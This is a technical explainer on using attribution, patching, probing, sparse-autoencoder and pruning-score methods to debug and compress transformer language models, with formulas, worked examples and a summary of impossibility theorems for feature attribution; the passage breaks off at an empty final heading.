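# Using model explanations to debug and compress deployed language models: what they are relied on for and what they can deliver

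## What model explanations are and the two jobs they are given

A large language model is a neural network that takes a sequence of words and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. It repeats this step to produce an answer, a summary or a program. Training sets the model's billions of weights automatically, and nobody can tell from looking at them why the model gave one answer and not another. Explanation methods are meant to show why. An explanation, in this technical sense, is any account, drawn from a model's inputs, weights or internal states, of why the model gave an output. Examples include a score for each word of the prompt and a list of the components the answer depended on.

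When a user asks a chatbot to explain its answer, it gives a different kind of explanation, which is more text from the same process that produced the answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on these self-explanations, warns that they can convince a reader without reflecting what influenced the model's prediction.

Engineers use explanations for two jobs, debugging and compression. In debugging, they start from a wrong output and look for its cause and a fix. In compression, they look for parts of the model, or of its working memory, that they can remove so that the model needs fewer resources to run. Both jobs depend on how closely the explanation matches what the model computes, but they can tolerate very different amounts of mismatch.

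### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for finding and altering the parts of a model responsible for a given behaviour, and sets out the vocabulary that most of this literature uses.

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running internal state that the model keeps at each token position. The state then passes through a stack of layers. Every layer contains an attention block and a feed-forward block, and each block computes an update and adds it to the stream. Leaving out some normalisation steps, one layer does this:

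$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + f^{l}$$

Here $x^l$ is the state that enters layer $l$, $a^l$ is the output of the attention block, and $f^l$ is the output of the feed-forward block, which takes $x^l + a^l$ as input.

An attention block has several attention heads that work in parallel. For each token position, a head assigns attention weights, which add up to one, to that position and the ones before it. The head mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights and adds the mixture to the stream at the current position. Feed-forward layers transform the state at each position separately, through a wide row of hidden units called neurons.

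After the last layer, the model multiplies the state by the unembedding matrix to get one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. A standard function turns the logits into probabilities. A program picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so everything the model has generated becomes part of its input.

Because the blocks only add to the stream, an analyst can write the final state as a sum with one term for each head and each feed-forward layer, then examine how much each term raised or lowered a chosen logit. Much of the work on explaining transformers relies on this property. The computation is more complex than the sum makes it look, because a later layer can cancel what an earlier one added, and what a block adds depends on everything before it.

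### The families of explanation

Input attribution gives each input token a score for its contribution to a chosen output, and software usually displays the scores as a heat map over the text. Some methods take the derivative of a logit with respect to the token's vector; others delete the token and measure the change. With generated text, the analyst has to define the chosen output carefully. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If the question is what made *noir* the likely next token, *Le chien est* should receive much of the score, because those words are input by that point. If the question is which word of the prompt accounts for the meaning of *noir*, the answer is *black*. The same method applied to the same model produces either map, depending on which tokens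 the analyst allows to receive a score.

Attention weights need no extra method, since the model computes them anyway. They look like an explanation because they show how much each position in a head drew on each other position, but they don't show what information the head took or whether any later layer used it.

A probe is a small classifier, often a linear one, that an analyst trains to recover a labelled property, such as the language of the text or the truth of a statement, from the internal states of a frozen model. By training one probe per layer, the analyst can see at which layers the property becomes easy to recover. High accuracy proves that the information is present but not that the model uses it, a warning Zhang and colleagues repeat wherever they discuss probes.

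Learned features are used because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual account is that the network represents more concepts than its state has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction. A sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network, is meant to separate these concepts. It expands the state into a list that is typically 16 to 128 times longer, under a penalty that keeps most entries at zero, and then rebuilds the original state from the list. Each entry corresponds to a direction, and people or another model label it by looking at the texts that activate it most. An explanation can then read "the feature for food was active" instead of citing neuron numbers. However, the rebuilt state only approximates the original, and the errors can accumulate over the layers.

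A circuit is a set of components and connections that carries out one behaviour. Zhang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still produces the target output when the analyst disables every other connection. One circuit they describe lets a small model complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Some heads in it copy the correct name forward, while others suppress it. Circuits show how components combine, which a ranked list of components cannot, but they hold only for the behaviour, measure and contrasting inputs that the analyst chose.

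Zhang and colleagues rank these methods by how much support they give to a causal claim. Circuit discovery and methods that intervene on a component and measure the effect provide strong support but are resource-intensive. Gradients provide moderate support, and probes provide weak support. Picking out heads or features by the size of their attention weights or activations takes few resources but provides only correlational evidence. The ranking is based on the logic of each method, and experiments are needed to establish how often each one is right.

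### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can fail in a way its reader cannot notice. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two qualities that earlier work often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people. Faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output.

They illustrate the difference with an invented system that shows users a heat map over the input text. The map highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users soon do better at their task because they can tell from the type of token highlighted whether to trust the answer. The explanations would therefore succeed in a study that measured user performance. But the system chooses the specific tokens at random, so an engineer who edited them to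 repair a wrong answer would be making random edits.

Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement has no place in a test of faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. The test should instead measure how the model behaves when parts of the input are erased. Erasing the parts that the explanation ranks highest should change the output, and erasing the lowest-ranked parts should not. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree. An explanation is shorter than the computation it summarises, so a critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. The useful question is whether the explanation is faithful enough for its intended use, on a given model and kind of input.

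### What debugging needs and what compression needs

A faithful explanation can still lead to a wrong diagnosis. Nguyen describes a practitioner whose model has put an invented fact into a summary. The practitioner computes an attribution map for the invented token over the source document and the summary so far. Most of the score falls on the few summary words just before the invention, and little falls on the source. This map faithfully shows which tokens helped to predict the next one, but not which passage of the source led to the invented content. The practitioner could easily, and wrongly, conclude from it that the source played no part and that the repair lies in how the model generates text. To find the passage, the practitioner has to hold the summary so far fixed and let only source tokens receive a score. That second map may well point to a particular span of the document, and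 so to a different repair.

An explanation used for debugging must therefore concern the particular output that went wrong, since an average over many inputs may miss the case. It must also identify a cause that an engineer can change, such as a passage, an instruction, a batch of training data, or a component. A finding that two layers interact is little help in fixing a bug. A successful repair does not fully confirm the diagnosis, because rewording a prompt or retraining a model can remove an error for reasons unrelated to the supposed cause.

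To compress a model, an engineer has to find the parts that can be removed with the least loss. In pruning, the engineer runs the model on a sample of texts, called calibration data, computes an importance score for every weight, head or layer, and removes the parts with the lowest scores. Nobody needs to know what those parts did. Only the bottom of the ranking has to be roughly right, and several different selections may work equally well. Most importantly, the engineer can run the smaller model and compare it with the original, which will reveal bad scores if the comparison covers what the pruning damaged.

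Both jobs go back to a measure that Mozer and Smolensky proposed in *Skeletonization* (1988). They defined the relevance of a unit in a neural network as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. Computing this directly takes a full pass through the training data for every unit, so they estimated it from a derivative. Their procedure was to train the network, remove the least relevant unit, retrain, and repeat. They proposed using the measure both to understand what a network does and to improve its performance, and saw no conflict between the two aims.

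In the simplest example, the relevance score works well as an explanation. One of the four inputs was enough to determine the answer, and two others were partly correlated with the answer. The connection weights only followed these correlations, at 3.15 for the decisive input and 1.23 and 0.83 for the two redundant ones. The relevance score was 5.36 for the decisive input and negligible for the rest.

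Another example from the same paper shows that the unit to trim first can be the one an engineer most needs to understand, although Mozer and Smolensky did not draw that conclusion. A network with two hidden units learned a rule that covered 15 of 16 cases and an exception that covered the last. The unit for the rule had an average relevance of 1.49, and the unit for the exception had 0.17. Trimming removes the exception unit first, which is correct if the aim is to minimize loss. But an engineer investigating a bug in the sixteenth case needs to examine that unit.

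The other example was a network that sorted drawings of trains into eastbound and westbound using seven features. Either of two pairs of features was sufficient, but the trained network used nearly all seven because six were partly correlated with the answer. Trimming it to two inputs left a sufficient pair in all 100 runs, while random removal would be expected to do so 9.5% of the time (two of the 21 possible pairs are sufficient). The trimming succeeded completely as compression, but it gives a false account of the original network, because retraining between cuts had produced a different network that used only two features.

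The same idea soon spread to single connections. *Skeletonization* (Mache, 1995), a page from a neural-network manual, lists the technique alongside two related methods that prune connections, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, and calls the score "saliency". Later work on explanation used the word for a score given to the parts of an input. A common attribution score, the gradient multiplied by the input, is also the same first-order estimate of what would happen if the part were removed.

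Researchers have recently asked what explaining models is useful for. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) defines research on explaining models as actionable if its findings guide decisions that serve some purpose outside that research. The paper calls for researchers to say who would act on a finding and how, to carry out the action, and to compare the result with ordinary alternatives such as rewriting the prompt or fine-tuning (training the model a little further). Its table of audiences gives deployment engineers the task of debugging failures in a particular application. It concedes that many lines of work do not yet have decisive evidence of an advantage over simpler methods. In *Toward Scalable and Actionable Interpretability*, a talk that also argues for actionable research, Belinkov admits that the field has so far dealt mostly with simple tasks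 and small models.

*Locate, Steer, and Improve* is more confident. It gathers over 200 papers under a scheme of locating the responsible component, intervening on it and so improving the model. It divides the applications into alignment, capability and efficiency. A collection of published applications shows how widely people have tried these methods but provides little evidence of how often they fail.

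### Deployed systems and who can look inside them

Users of a product rarely interact with a model alone. In a typical system, a retrieval step fetches documents relevant to the question, and a prompt template combines them with standing instructions and the user's words. The model generates a reply, and filters check both the input and the output. A serving engine runs the model for many users at once and maintains the key-value cache, which stores per-token states so the engine doesn't have to recompute them for earlier text.

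Any of these stages can cause a bad answer, and an explanation of the model covers only one of them. The documentation for LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to models from many companies, describes filters that can block a reply or mask parts of it after the model has finished. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes a layer that lets software written for OpenAI's interface call Claude models. OpenAI's interface allows system and developer instructions anywhere in a conversation, but the layer handles them differently, and it silently ignores most settings it does not support. The model may therefore not receive the prompt as written, and an engineer who works from the written prompt may be explaining the wrong input.

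How much of a model someone can examine depends on their access to it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) distinguishes black-box access (sending inputs and reading outputs) from white-box access, which includes weights, internal activations, gradients and the ability to fine-tune. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as seeing the probabilities of the output tokens. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares a black-box auditor to someone who may crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who may also inspect every component.

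The company that developed a model has white-box access, and so, for most purposes, does anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. They can compute every kind of explanation described above, while a customer of a closed model can compute hardly any. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, lists what a customer may send, including developer instructions, user messages, tool results and markers for the end of a reusable stretch of prompt. The customer gets back a completion, often without token probabilities, which would at least provide a number to explain. A post in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* reproduces an OpenAI error message stating that they are not available for reasoning models, and *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, the Chinese edition of Anthropic's compatibility page, lists the field for them as always empty.

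The customer can still experiment on the input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) includes a test that changes the input, has the model write again, and uses a second model to judge whether the new text still supports the original sentence. Nguyen's distinction also applies here, because generating a new text answers a different question from scoring the original sentence under a changed prompt, which requires token probabilities. The experiment also measures the entire system, including any safeguards around the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that such safeguards can hide what the model itself is able to do. They can also hide why it did something.

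The division is even sharper for compression. A customer can shorten the prompt, but only someone who has the weights can remove an attention head or a layer, and only someone who runs the serving engine can choose what stays in the cache.

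## How explanation scores are computed and turned into a diagnosis or a cut

To compute an attribution score, an analyst picks one model output, usually the logit of a token, and estimates how much each input token or model part contributed to it. The most direct method is to remove one token or part, run another forward pass and measure how much the output changes. One pass per token is practical for a short prompt, but real inputs can be long. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied failures on agent tasks with an average input of 12,374 tokens. For an input of that length, deleting tokens one at a time would take more than 12,000 passes to explain one wrong token.

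Most methods therefore estimate the effect of removal from derivatives, as Mozer and Smolensky did. One backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives the derivative of the chosen number with respect to every internal value.

### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

Write $f(x)$ for the chosen number and $x_t$ for the vector of token $t$. The gradient $\nabla_{x_t} f$ lists how fast $f$ changes as each entry of that vector changes. Gradient times input is the dot product of the two:

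$$R_t = \nabla_{x_t} f(x) \cdot x_t$$

The score estimates how much $f$ would fall if the token's vector were replaced with zeros, assuming $f$ changes linearly as the vector shrinks to zero. Computing it takes one forward and one backward pass, regardless of input length.

The assumption often fails. For example, a function of one input might equal $x$ up to $x = 1$ and stay at 1 after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is also zero, but setting the input to zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

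Integrated gradients correct this by averaging the gradient along a path from a baseline input $x'$ to the real one:

$$R_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

With a baseline of zero, the slope in the example is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 1, the true drop. In general, the scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$. Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path, and each point needs its own forward and backward pass.

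The analyst also has to choose the baseline, and a baseline of zero vectors doesn't correspond to any text. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) left integrated gradients out of its comparison partly for this reason. In ordinary use nobody knows the right explanation, so the analyst has nothing to tune the baseline or the number of points against.

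### Layer-wise relevance propagation and AttnLRP

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output among the parts of the network one layer at a time, from the top down. The chosen logit is the starting stock of relevance. In a linear layer, input $a_i$ reaches output $z_j$ through the weight $w_{ij}$, and each input receives relevance in proportion to what it put in:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j$$

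The small constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. Suppose an output of 5 is the sum of two contributions, 6 and −1, and holds 10 units of relevance. The inputs then receive 12 and −2, which still total 10. Because relevance is conserved in this way, an analyst can read the input scores as shares of the output logit. The network's bias terms also receive a share, so the input scores sum exactly to the logit only when there are no bias terms.

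Relevance is harder to divide up in attention because a head multiplies attention weights by value vectors, and both depend on the input. The value vectors hold the information the head retrieves from each position. The weights come from comparing a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each available position, then applying a softmax so that they add up to one. An earlier version of LRP, by Ali and colleagues, treated the attention weights as constants, which assigns all the relevance to the value vectors. The explanation therefore covers what the head retrieved but not why it attended to those positions.

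Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, derived rules for the missing steps. When two quantities are multiplied, each gets half of the relevance. For the softmax, with inputs $x_i$, outputs $s_i$ and relevance $R'_i$ arriving at each output, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i\Big(R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j\Big)$$

AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve total relevance. A softmax over $N$ zeros still outputs $1/N$ everywhere, so part of its output cannot be attributed to any input, and the rule discards that part. For the normalisation steps, AttnLRP holds the scaling factor constant, because a plain linear approximation would lose nearly all the relevance there. If a model copies the wrong name because a head attended to the wrong place, AttnLRP can pass relevance through the query and key to the words that made the head attend there, which the version with constant attention weights cannot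 do.

*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) notes that LRP is identical to gradient times input for a linear layer without the $\epsilon$ term, and that the two methods differ only at the non-linear parts. Arras and colleagues prove that an ordinary backward pass can compute AttnLRP if certain quantities are treated as constants. For a product $ab$, the program adds $\tfrac{1}{2}ab$ to a copy of $\tfrac{1}{2}ab$ that is treated as a constant. This leaves the value unchanged but halves the derivative, which is the half-and-half rule. The method requires one forward and one backward pass, and their implementation ran about 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the original AttnLRP software.

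Achtibat and colleagues tested faithfulness by replacing tokens in order of their explanation scores and measuring how the output changed. On next-word prediction with Llama 2, AttnLRP scored 10.93, a method that weights attention by gradients scored 9.79, integrated gradients scored 4.05, and gradient times input scored 0.18. Assigning explanation scores at random gave −0.07.

A later comparison on different models gave less uniform results. Arras and colleagues had models choose between the singular and plural form of a verb, then checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. On Llama-3.2-1B, it was in 88% of cases for AttnLRP and 37% for gradient times input, against 24% for random scores. On GPT-2 small, however, AttnLRP reached only 71%, below the 74% of the constant-weight version and the 87% of ALTI-Logit, a related method that does not trace contributions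 back through the feed-forward blocks. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal. A ranking of methods on one model family may therefore not hold for another. The test also assumes that a model that picks the right verb form got it from the subject, which is likely but not certain.

The same backward pass also scores every internal state and neuron. Achtibat and colleagues gave the small model Phi-1.5 the prompt "The ice bear lives in the", which it continued with "Arctic", and traced the relevance to a neuron in layer 17 that responds to text about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly amplified another one associated with sweets, the model placed ice bears in a candy store. This confirms that the two neurons can move the output in the expected direction, but not how much the "cold" neuron mattered by itself, because they changed both at once.

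Scores for internal states don't show how relevance travelled between them. Tan and colleagues connect the states into an attribution graph, whose edges show how much relevance passed from a state in one layer to a state in the layer below. Computing the edges naively takes a separate backward pass for every state in every layer. They pack many states into one batch, drop those with little relevance, and sum the entries of each state's vector so that the graph has one node per token and layer. They can add individual neurons back later for the part of the graph that looks important.

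### Ablation, activation patching and attribution patching

Ablation removes a component, usually by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and measures the effect directly. The measurement is exact, but its meaning depends on the replacement. If the replacement puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, it can disrupt later layers for reasons unrelated to the component's function.

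Activation patching takes the replacement from another real run. Jafari and colleagues used pairs of short stories in which one person gives an object to another, with the giver and the receiver swapped between the two prompts and every other token the same. The analyst runs the second prompt, $x'$, and saves the activations, meaning the outputs of each component. The analyst then runs the original prompt, $x$, overwrites the activation $a_n$ of one component with the saved value, and records the change in a measure $L$, such as the difference between the logits of the two names:

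$$c(n) = L\big(x \mid a_n \leftarrow a_n(x')\big) - L(x)$$

Every component needs its own forward pass. It is also hard to write a suitable second prompt for many real failures, as Tan and colleagues note, because the two prompts must differ only in the respect that matters.

Attribution patching estimates $c(n)$ for all components together. It assumes that $L$ responds in a straight line and multiplies the change in the activation by the slope:

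$$\hat{c}(n) = \big(a_n(x') - a_n(x)\big)\cdot \frac{\partial L(x)}{\partial a_n}$$

This is the first-order term of a Taylor series. Two forward passes supply the activations, and one backward pass supplies all the gradients. The term has the same form as gradient times input, but it replaces a component's activation with the value from a real alternative input instead of zero.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the formula to the connections between components. They averaged the scores over many pairs of prompts, sorted them by absolute size and kept the top ones as a circuit. The method is useless if $L$ measures how far the patched model's probabilities have moved from the original ones, because that distance is at its minimum of zero before any patching, which makes every slope and every score zero. Syed and colleagues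 instead used task measures such as the logit difference. Because the straight-line estimate can be poor, they recommend exact patching on the connections kept after the first sorting.

*RelP* uses the same formula and the same amount of compute, but replaces the slope with the corresponding LRP coefficient, the factor that multiplies an activation to give its relevance. On the naming task, Jafari and colleagues found that this agreed with exact patching better than the slope did in all eight models they tried.

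### The contrastive target

All these methods need a number to explain, and the logit of the wrong token is often a poor choice. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with *is*. The logit of *is* is high largely because the sentence needs a verb, which raises the logit of *are* too. A map of that single logit will therefore include many influences unrelated to the mistake.

The contrastive target is the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the right one:

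$$\Delta\ell = \ell_{\text{wrong}} - \ell_{\text{right}} = h \cdot (u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}})$$

Here $h$ is the final state at the position before the error, and $u$ is a token's column in the unembedding matrix. Taking the difference cancels anything that raises both logits equally, and the result is the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. A positive score means that a token pushed the model towards the error, and a negative score means that it pushed the model away from it. In the example, we would expect *cabinet* to have a positive score and *keys* a negative one.

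A contrastive explanation shows why a model chose one output over another. Arras and colleagues, who credit the idea to Yin and Neubig, use it to explain the choice between two verb forms. Its main advantage for debugging is that it addresses the engineer's question of why the model preferred this answer to the correct one. The explanation depends on the alternative, so a map comparing *is* with *are* concerns number, while one comparing *is* with *was* concerns tense.

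To find the two tokens in a long answer, Tan and colleagues defined the wrong token as the earliest one at which the answer goes wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The right token had to be a highly ranked alternative that led to a correct answer when substituted at that point. Most of the failures they collected had no such token. They also required $\Delta\ell$ to exceed 1, which means that the model favoured the wrong token by odds of at least 2.7 to 1. A smaller gap could be partly due to rounding error, since running a model at lower numerical precision can shift $\Delta\ell$ by about 0.5.

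### Linear probes and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe estimates the probability that a text has some property $y$ from the state at layer $l$:

$$p(y = 1 \mid x^l) = \sigma(w \cdot x^l + b)$$

The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The analyst fits $w$ and $b$ to states saved from labelled texts and measures accuracy on texts not used for fitting. This requires one forward pass per text and a small amount of training for each layer.

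If a probe recovers the correct date from layer 15 and the model still writes the wrong one, an engineer might start looking in the later layers. But the probe's formula includes neither the model's output logits nor anything computed after layer $l$, so the probe cannot show that the model used the date. Amnesic probing, a method by Elazar and colleagues, tests whether a model uses a property by removing it from the internal states and checking whether the model's predictions change.

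A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It computes its long list $z$ from a state $x$, and the approximate state $\hat{x}$ from the list:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_k |z_k|$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises active entries, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Other versions enforce sparsity differently. Each column $d_k$ of $W_d$ is the direction of one learned feature, and $z_k$ is how active that feature is.

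An active feature, too, may have had no effect on the output. To estimate its contribution, an analyst can apply gradient times input to the feature:

$$R_k = z_k \,\big(d_k \cdot \nabla_x f\big)$$

Once the autoencoder is trained, this takes little more compute than a forward and a backward pass. The training itself takes much more, and each model needs its own autoencoders, usually one per layer. Tan and colleagues chose LRP over methods of this kind because of the compute that training requires and because the existing tools mostly handle short prompts.

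### Scores for pruning

The pruning score that takes the least compute is the absolute size of a weight, $|w_{ij}|$, which can be calculated without running the model on any text. Its weakness is that a neuron with large weights may hardly ever be active, as Hatefi, Dreyer and colleagues (2025) observe in *Attribution-guided Pruning for Compression, Circuit Discovery, and Targeted Correction in LLMs*.

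Wanda, a score that Sun and colleagues introduced, also takes the input into account:

$$S_{ij} = |w_{ij}| \cdot \lVert X_i \rVert_2$$

$X_i$ is the list of values that input $i$ took over all the tokens of the calibration data, and its norm is the square root of the sum of their squares. Suppose two weights, 0.9 and 0.2, lead into the same neuron, their input norms are 0.1 and 5, and one of them must be removed. Pruning by magnitude removes the 0.2. The Wanda scores are $0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.09$ and $0.2 \times 5 = 1.0$, so Wanda removes the 0.9 instead.

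Wanda correctly measures how much deleting a weight changes the neuron's output. The change on each token is the weight times its input, and the Wanda score is the norm of these changes over the calibration data. Deleting the larger weight changes the output by 0.09, while deleting the smaller one changes it by 1.0, about eleven times as much. Whether the change matters to the model's answer depends on the later layers, which the score doesn't take into account.

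Relevance brings them in. Hatefi and colleagues give each weight the relevance that flows through it, and average over $n$ reference texts:

$$\bar{R}_{w_{ij}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{texts}} a_i w_{ij}\, \frac{R_j}{z_j}$$

The product $a_i w_{ij}$ is the quantity Wanda measures. The extra factor $R_j / z_j$ reflects how the rest of the network used the neuron's output. If the input with norm 5 were large only on tokens where later layers did not use this neuron's output, relevance could again rank the 0.9 weight highest.

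Computing relevance takes a backward pass as well as a forward pass for each text, while Wanda needs only the forward pass. Relevance can also score larger units, including attention heads, which Wanda cannot score. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, had already adapted LRP to score heads by stopping the backward calculation at the layer of interest. For plain compression, the additional information has helped little so far, since Wanda did slightly better overall in the main comparison by Hatefi and colleagues.

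The reference texts determine which components count as unimportant. Scores computed on general text measure how much each component matters for general use. To try to correct an unwanted behaviour, such as toxic replies, Hatefi and colleagues also compute relevance on prompts that draw it out, and subtract that from relevance on general text. They first remove the components with the lowest difference, which matter most to the unwanted behaviour relative to everything else.

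For whole layers, Tropeano, Maistro and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Go Breaking My LLM*, use a score that they credit to Men and colleagues. It compares the state before and after the layer:

$$S_l = 1 - \frac{x_{\text{in}} \cdot x_{\text{out}}}{\lVert x_{\text{in}} \rVert\, \lVert x_{\text{out}} \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when the two vectors point in the same direction. A layer that barely changes the state's direction scores near 0 and is removed first. The calculation needs only forward passes, and Tropeano and colleagues ran it on eight sequences of 2,048 tokens.

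Cosine similarity ignores length, so a layer that doubled the state without changing its direction would score 0. A small change in direction can also decide an answer. If the state has length 10 and the layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to it, the score is only 0.005, even though the update might point along $u_{\text{wrong}} - u_{\text{right}}$.

### Which scores explain an output

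An explanation in the full sense accounts for a particular output, so its formula must contain that output. Gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and attribution patching meet this condition, and so do ablation and activation patching when the analyst measures a chosen logit. A score can meet this condition and still be unfaithful, as the results for gradient times input show. Ablation and activation patching measure a real effect, but only for the replacement the analyst chose, while the other four methods give estimates.

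Probes and sparse autoencoders describe what a model's internal state contains. The description becomes part of an explanation when an intervention or a gradient connects it to the output.

Weight magnitude measures only size. Wanda measures how much deleting a weight would change the next value in the network, and the cosine score measures how much a layer changes the direction of the state. Neither formula refers to the model's output, and replacing every layer above would change neither score. These scores can still be good guides to what to cut. Averaged relevance begins as a set of explanations, one for each reference text, but the average no longer explains any of those outputs. A weight that was decisive for one text but irrelevant to the rest will have a low average, like the unit for the exception in Mozer and Smolensky's network.

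### From a failed output to a suspected cause

An engineer who has the model's weights can proceed as follows.

1. Reproduce the failure from the exact text the model received, including the template and any retrieved documents. Have the program always pick the most probable token, so that the same input gives the same answer.
2. Find the first token at which the answer goes wrong.
3. Choose the token that should have stood there. Substitute it, let the model continue, and check that the answer comes out right. Check also that $\Delta\ell$ is large enough to be worth explaining.
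4. Decide which tokens may receive a score, for example only those of the source document when a summary contains an invented fact.
5. Compute the scores for $\Delta\ell$ with AttnLRP or another method that needs a single backward pass. Look for the largest positive scores, which mark what favoured the error, and for words that should have counted against it but scored near zero.
6. Turn the pattern into a claim that could be false, for example that an outdated paragraph in the prompt supplied the wrong date.
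7. Test the claim by deleting or replacing that paragraph, or by patching the suspected component, and measure $\Delta\ell$ again. Do the same with a part of similar size that scored low. If the gap closes as much in both cases, the scores have not located the cause.
8. Make the repair and run it on other inputs, including some that the model used to get right.

### From calibration data to a pruned model

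1. Choose calibration texts that resemble what the model will have to handle. Hatefi and colleagues used 128 sequences of 2,048 tokens from C4, a large collection of web text, and repeated the procedure with three different samples.
2. Run the model on them and record what the score requires: input norms for Wanda, relevance for LRP, or the states before and after each layer for the cosine score.
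3. Compute a score for every weight, head or layer that is a candidate for removal.
4. Decide which scores to compare with each other. For compression, Hatefi and colleagues ranked weights only against others in the same row of a weight matrix, so that every row lost the same share. To isolate a circuit with LRP, they ranked weights across the whole model.
5. Set the lowest-scoring weights to zero, or take out the lowest-scoring layers. Zeros scattered through a matrix often bring no gain in speed on standard hardware, whereas removing a whole layer does.
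6. Compare the pruned model with the original on texts that played no part in the scoring. Hatefi and colleagues measured how well it predicted Wikipedia text and how accurately it answered questions from seven benchmarks. Tropeano and colleagues removed attention layers one at a time, up to 16, and evaluated the model after each removal, so that they could see where its performance began to fall.

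## What can be proved about explanation scores

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some common questions, the scores from integrated gradients are less safe to act on than a plain gradient. They look safer because they always add up to a known total.

### The impossibility theorem

The theorem covers every scoring method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores of all the input features always add up to

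$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}\, f(X)$$

Here $\mu$ is the baseline, which can be one reference input or a distribution of them. If a model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a linear method gives each feature the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. SHAP is a widely used method that averages the effect of adding a feature over all the orders in which the features could be added.

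The theorem also requires the class of models to include functions that behave near $x$ in whatever way the user is asking about and continue as piecewise linear functions elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Some of the baseline must also lie outside the neighbourhood of $x$ that interests the user.

The user wants to know how the output responds when one feature moves a little from its current value. Does raising the feature raise the output, for instance, or does the output ignore it? The user sees only the score and applies some rule to choose between two possible behaviours. The rule's specificity is its chance of accepting the first behaviour when the model has it. Its sensitivity is its chance of rejecting the first behaviour when the model has the second. Both are worst cases over all the models in the class. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that every rule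 obeys

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin without looking at the score gives equality. No rule based on the score alone can therefore guarantee more than guessing does.

A small example shows why. With a single feature, completeness alone fixes the score at $f(x) - f(x')$, so the score depends only on the model's outputs at the input and the baseline. Take $x = 2$ and a baseline of 0. One model computes $x/2$. Another computes $2x$ up to $x = 1$ and $3 - x$ after that. Both output 1 at $x = 2$ and 0 at the baseline, so both get a score of 1. But raising $x$ slightly increases the first model's output and lowers the second's, a difference that the plain gradient does show (0.5 for the first and −1 for the second). The general proof works the same way. It fixes any behaviour near $x$, then changes the function further away until the score reaches any chosen value.

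Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, because a worst-case result would matter little if the models that produce it were rare. For models of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear score disagrees with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks, none of them language models, on each of five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every test. Gradients and other local methods did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did so on the image datasets.

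The theorem does not apply to methods that lack one of the properties, such as the plain gradient or AttnLRP, whose softmax rule discards some relevance, but this is not evidence that those methods are reliable. Training may also produce models with more structure than the theorem assumes, and on a linear model all these methods are right. The theorem concerns small changes, while an engineer who suspects a paragraph usually wants to know what the model would do without it. A complete score answers that question exactly when there is only one feature and the baseline is its removal, but with several features completeness guarantees only that the scores add up to the correct total.

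### Asking the model directly

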